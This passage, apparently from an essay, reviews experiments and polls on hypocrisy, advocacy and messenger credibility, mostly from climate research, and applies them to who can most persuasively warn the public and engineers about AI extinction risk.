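| Highly sustainable | 0.57 | 0.56 | 2.97 | 2.95 |

Credibility runs from −1 to +1. Interest is how likely participants said they were to look into the programme, from 1 to 5.

Across both roles, the unsustainable Branner was far less credible than the moderate one (d = 1.02), though this scale also includes the item about consistency. Interest in the programme fell less (d = 0.28). It dropped by 0.51 points when Branner was a scientist and by 0.18 when she was a neighbour. Sparkman and Attari suggest that people hold experts to a higher standard.

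Branner admitted her faults openly, but this didn't protect her. In Jordan and colleagues' research, hypocrites who confessed avoided extra blame. However, people may forgive someone's failings and still see no reason to follow her advice. The Branner experiment had no version in which somebody else revealed her faults, so her confession may still have helped a little.

The exemplary Branner was as credible as the moderate one, and interest in the programme was only 0.10 points lower (d = −0.09), a difference that wasn't statistically significant (p = .09). The 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 0.23 points to a gain of 0.02, so even the largest plausible penalty for being exemplary is smaller than the 0.33 points the unsustainable Branner lost. Sparkman and Attari call this "partial evidence" of do-gooder derogation, which overstates the result. They had expected the penalty to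 fall mainly on the neighbour, because people compare themselves more with those close to them, but it was about the same size for the scientist.

However, Sparkman and Attari didn't ask participants whether they liked the advocate. A person can trust a neighbour who never flies, and look into the programme, but still want to avoid her. Sparkman and Attari also note that some participants may not have known that cheese or flights matter much for the climate, in which case they had little to feel guilty about. So although the experiment is good evidence that an exemplary life doesn't make an advocate much less persuasive, it is poor evidence about whether people resent her for it.

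### Conduct as a sign of belief

An advocate's conduct may matter because listeners can infer from it what she believes. People have more reason to believe someone who says a wild mushroom is safe if that person also eats it. *Credibility-Enhancing Displays Promote the Provision of Non-Normative Public Goods* (Kraft-Todd, Bollinger and colleagues, 2018) applied this idea to a campaign for home solar panels in 56 Connecticut towns. Each town had a volunteer "ambassador", and about a third of the ambassadors bought panels through the campaign themselves.

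Ambassadors who had bought solar panels themselves recruited more of their neighbours, about 19 extra households per town (95% confidence interval 4 to 34), according to a near-final draft of the paper. But keen ambassadors may have been more likely both to buy panels and to campaign hard. Since shade and roof shape have little to do with enthusiasm, the researchers compared ambassadors whose roofs suited solar panels with those whose roofs didn't, and the effect remained.

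In an online experiment with 200 people, an ambassador who had bought solar panels was again more persuasive than one who hadn't (d = 0.75). Another 399 people also "overheard" the ambassador say in private what he thought of solar power, and this mattered far more than whether he had panels. People's intention to buy averaged 4.89 out of 7 when he had no panels but privately believed in them, and 2.46 when he had panels but privately thought they weren't worthwhile.

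Kraft-Todd and colleagues conclude that dislike of hypocrites can't explain their results, because the hypocrite, the ambassador without panels, did better. But the other ambassador publicly recommended something he privately thought was a bad idea, which is arguably a worse deception. The experiment shows that people want to know what an advocate believes, but it doesn't show how much of their reaction is dislike of being misled.

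An AI executive who warns of extinction while building the technology is like someone who calls a mushroom poisonous but keeps eating it. Alex Wennerberg made much the same complaint about AI researchers. If the solar results apply here, other evidence that the executive believes the warning could partly make up for this. Dario Amodei's 2013 debate about superintelligence could serve the same purpose as the overheard conversation, because it took place before he had a company to promote.

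### What speaking out costs an expert

Kotcher and colleagues (2017) tested whether advocacy reduces a scientist's credibility, using Facebook posts about climate change by a fictional scientist. Each of their 1,235 participants read one of six posts, according to E Magazine's *Why Scientists Should Speak Out* and IFLScience. The posts ranged from stating a finding to calling for a particular policy. Only the call to build more nuclear power plants hurt the scientist's credibility, as PsyPost's *Public may be more accepting of advocacy by climate scientists* (2017) reports. A call to limit emissions from coal plants did not measurably reduce it.

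With about 200 people reading each post, the study could easily have missed a loss of credibility smaller than about d = 0.28. It also left out op-eds, rallies and civil disobedience, according to Eos.

*Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* also reports two new experiments, in which participants did rate activist scientists worse. In the first, 491 Americans each read about a scientist who attended rallies and wrote to politicians, and another who gave interviews and public lectures. They rated the activist slightly less competent (d = 0.15) and slightly more hypocritical (d = 0.10), but no less friendly or moral. In the second, with 636 people, police had arrested the activist for helping to block a railway. The effects were larger, both on the scientist's perceived expertise (d = 0.63) and on the credibility of the scientist's findings (d = 0.54). Participants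 also trusted the scientist's whole field a little less (d = 0.25).

The descriptions favoured the scientists who weren't activists, which may explain some of the difference in credibility. One non-activist claimed to present findings "as a neutral expert", while the activist in the same experiment saw no strong divide between research and activism. In the arrest experiment, the comparison scientist taught classes and gave "evidence-based information". Even the arrested scientist scored 6.71 out of 10 for credibility, compared with 8.15 for the comparison scientist, so *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists’ activism* shows that people thought somewhat less of an activist without rejecting them.

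An AI researcher's credibility may therefore depend more on which policy they support than on whether they speak out. Independent safety standards are popular, so a researcher who calls for them should lose little credibility. A permanent ban on superintelligence is more disputed, and calling for one could hurt a researcher's credibility as much as supporting nuclear power hurt Wilson's, or more.

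Wilson's readers were members of the public, but a researcher may care more about what colleagues think. *Advocacy – defending science or destroying it?*, based on interviews with 47 climate scientists, separates the fear of losing public trust from the fear that other scientists will question one's objectivity. Evidence about public trust doesn't show how colleagues will react, because an AI researcher could gain the public's trust through a television interview and lose the respect of her department.

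### Whom people trust about AI

No experiment published in 2025 or 2026 seems to have given people the same AI warning from different speakers. Engagious came closest when it dropped the company leaders whose warnings had failed to convince conservatives, but it changed the evidence at the same time. Researchers could test this properly and cheaply by attributing one short warning at random to an executive, a current employee, someone who had resigned, a professor or a local politician, and then asking separately whether people liked the speaker, believed the warning and supported the policy.

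Bryson Gillette's *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025) reports a survey that asked 2,000 American adults whom they trusted most for guidance on AI safety. University researchers came first, and international bodies, nonprofit researchers and independent technology journalists also did well. The Future of Life Institute, an advocacy group that published results from the survey, reports that 69% named AI researchers or international bodies, and that AI companies and their leaders did much worse.

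One in five people trusted nobody, and the share was 30% among those very concerned about AI's long-term effects. So some of the people most ready to believe a warning are also the hardest to find a trusted messenger for.

Adults in a May 2026 poll of 1,501 people likewise favoured scientists. In Washington AI Network's *New Survey on AI of 1,500+ U.S. Adults Finds a Sharp Divide* (2026), 54% trusted independent scientists at least somewhat to make decisions about AI, and 36% trusted Congress that much. Only 13% trusted the chief executives of AI companies a lot, and 34% didn't trust them at all. The network published the poll for a gala whose sponsors included Anthropic and Amazon. The agreement about scientists is fairly convincing because an advocacy group and an organisation with industry sponsors have opposite reasons to slant a poll.

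Adults in general said they would trust their member of Congress's judgement on AI regulation over an AI chief executive's by 34% to 26%, with the rest unsure. But people who used AI several times a day preferred the executive by 44% to 34%. These heavy users are also the members of the public most likely to feel accused when a campaigner condemns AI, so an executive might reach them better than a campaigner.

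Academics who warn about AI risk may meet backlash from some Republicans. The University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025 and found that AI wasn't a polarised issue, but Democrats and Republicans differed in how much they trusted scientists to keep the public's interests in mind. *Navigating the credibility risks of environmental scientists' activism* cites another American survey, in which 67% of Democrats and 35% of Republicans wanted scientists to take an active part in policy debates.

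All of these questions are about guidance, decisions and policy debates in general, and none asks whether people like the scientists who give warnings.

### The same speaker before two audiences

The claims below about particular kinds of speaker are inferences from the polls and from research on other subjects. They suggest that the best messenger for the public is often a poor one for engineers.

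Someone who makes a sacrifice by resigning gives the public good evidence that he believes his own warning. The reform experiment also suggests that strangers won't hold his years at an AI company against him. But his resignation could make his former colleagues feel accused, although the former colleagues who replied publicly to Jacob Coxon were mostly friendly.

To the public, a current employee such as Evan Hubinger is an expert who works for a company whose technology he says could kill everyone. In Sparkman and Attari's experiment, an expert with inconsistent habits lost the most. Engineers at the company have less reason to take offence, because he works there too and his warning doesn't imply that they should have left. He also knows the work, so they can't easily dismiss him as an outsider. He may be a better messenger than Coxon for changing minds inside a company.

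The public trusts executives least, but executives can make it safe for their own staff to agree with a warning. Academics are trusted most and usually have the least to gain from giving one, though engineers may doubt that a professor knows how a frontier lab works. Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio avoid some of that doubt because engineers use methods they helped invent.

People are probably less suspicious of a warning from someone on their own political side than from an opponent, so a campaign that wants to reach both sides needs speakers from both. Steve Bannon praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and a conservative who distrusts both professors and AI executives might listen to him. He would be a poor choice for a liberal audience, and his support might make some liberals trust the warning less.

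Ordinary people may be better messengers than advocates expect. When Branner was presented as a neighbour, the unsustainable version of him interested people in the programme nearly as much as the exemplary one did. Some AI safety groups are recruiting speakers from outside the field. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reports that in Berkeley, people who normally made videos about romance novels, climate change or tech tips got advice on how to explain that AI could wipe out humanity. Their followers may see them a little like neighbours, though nobody can speak about superintelligence from experience, as a neighbour can about green electricity. Followers who learn that a campaign recruited a video creator may also wonder whether the opinions are the creator's own.

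### What practising it would mean

What counts as hypocrisy depends on what an advocate asks for. A climate advocate who asks people to use less energy can use less herself, but AI risk advocates mostly ask for laws or agreements between companies, which no individual can carry out alone.

A lab employee who says that nobody should work at a frontier lab contradicts himself by staying, but one who wants the government to slow every company at once does not, much as a person can favour higher taxes without sending the treasury extra money. Listeners may not accept the distinction. In Attari and colleagues' experiment, a researcher's big house reduced support for the carbon tax he proposed, but he had also told the audience to save energy at home, so he was ignoring his own advice. The experiment doesn't show whether the house would have reduced support if he had asked only for the tax.

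When an employee stays to do safety work, outsiders find the motive harder to judge, because someone reducing the danger looks the same as someone enjoying the salary. People forgave the climate researcher's flights more easily than his house, perhaps because flying was part of the job. If they think about AI the same way, they may forgive a safety researcher for working at Anthropic more easily than for getting rich there. Giving away some of the money might partly help, as carbon offsets did.

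An advocate needs to refuse AI only if she asks others to refuse it. If she uses a chatbot to write an appeal urging people to cancel their subscriptions, critics will justifiably point out the inconsistency. An advocate who gives up AI completely resembles the exemplary Branner. Strangers would probably trust her no less for it, but colleagues who use chatbots all day might like her less. She would also know less about the systems she warns about, whereas Branner could give up flying without knowing less about the climate.

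A former insider can avoid some of the difficulty by talking about how he changed. Sparkman and Attari suggest that advocates who describe their own improvement may come across as people who, like their audience, haven't always acted well, though they didn't test this. Coxon could truthfully say that he used to do the work he now criticises. An engineer would find it harder to feel looked down on by someone who said, "I did this too, and for a long time I thought it was right."
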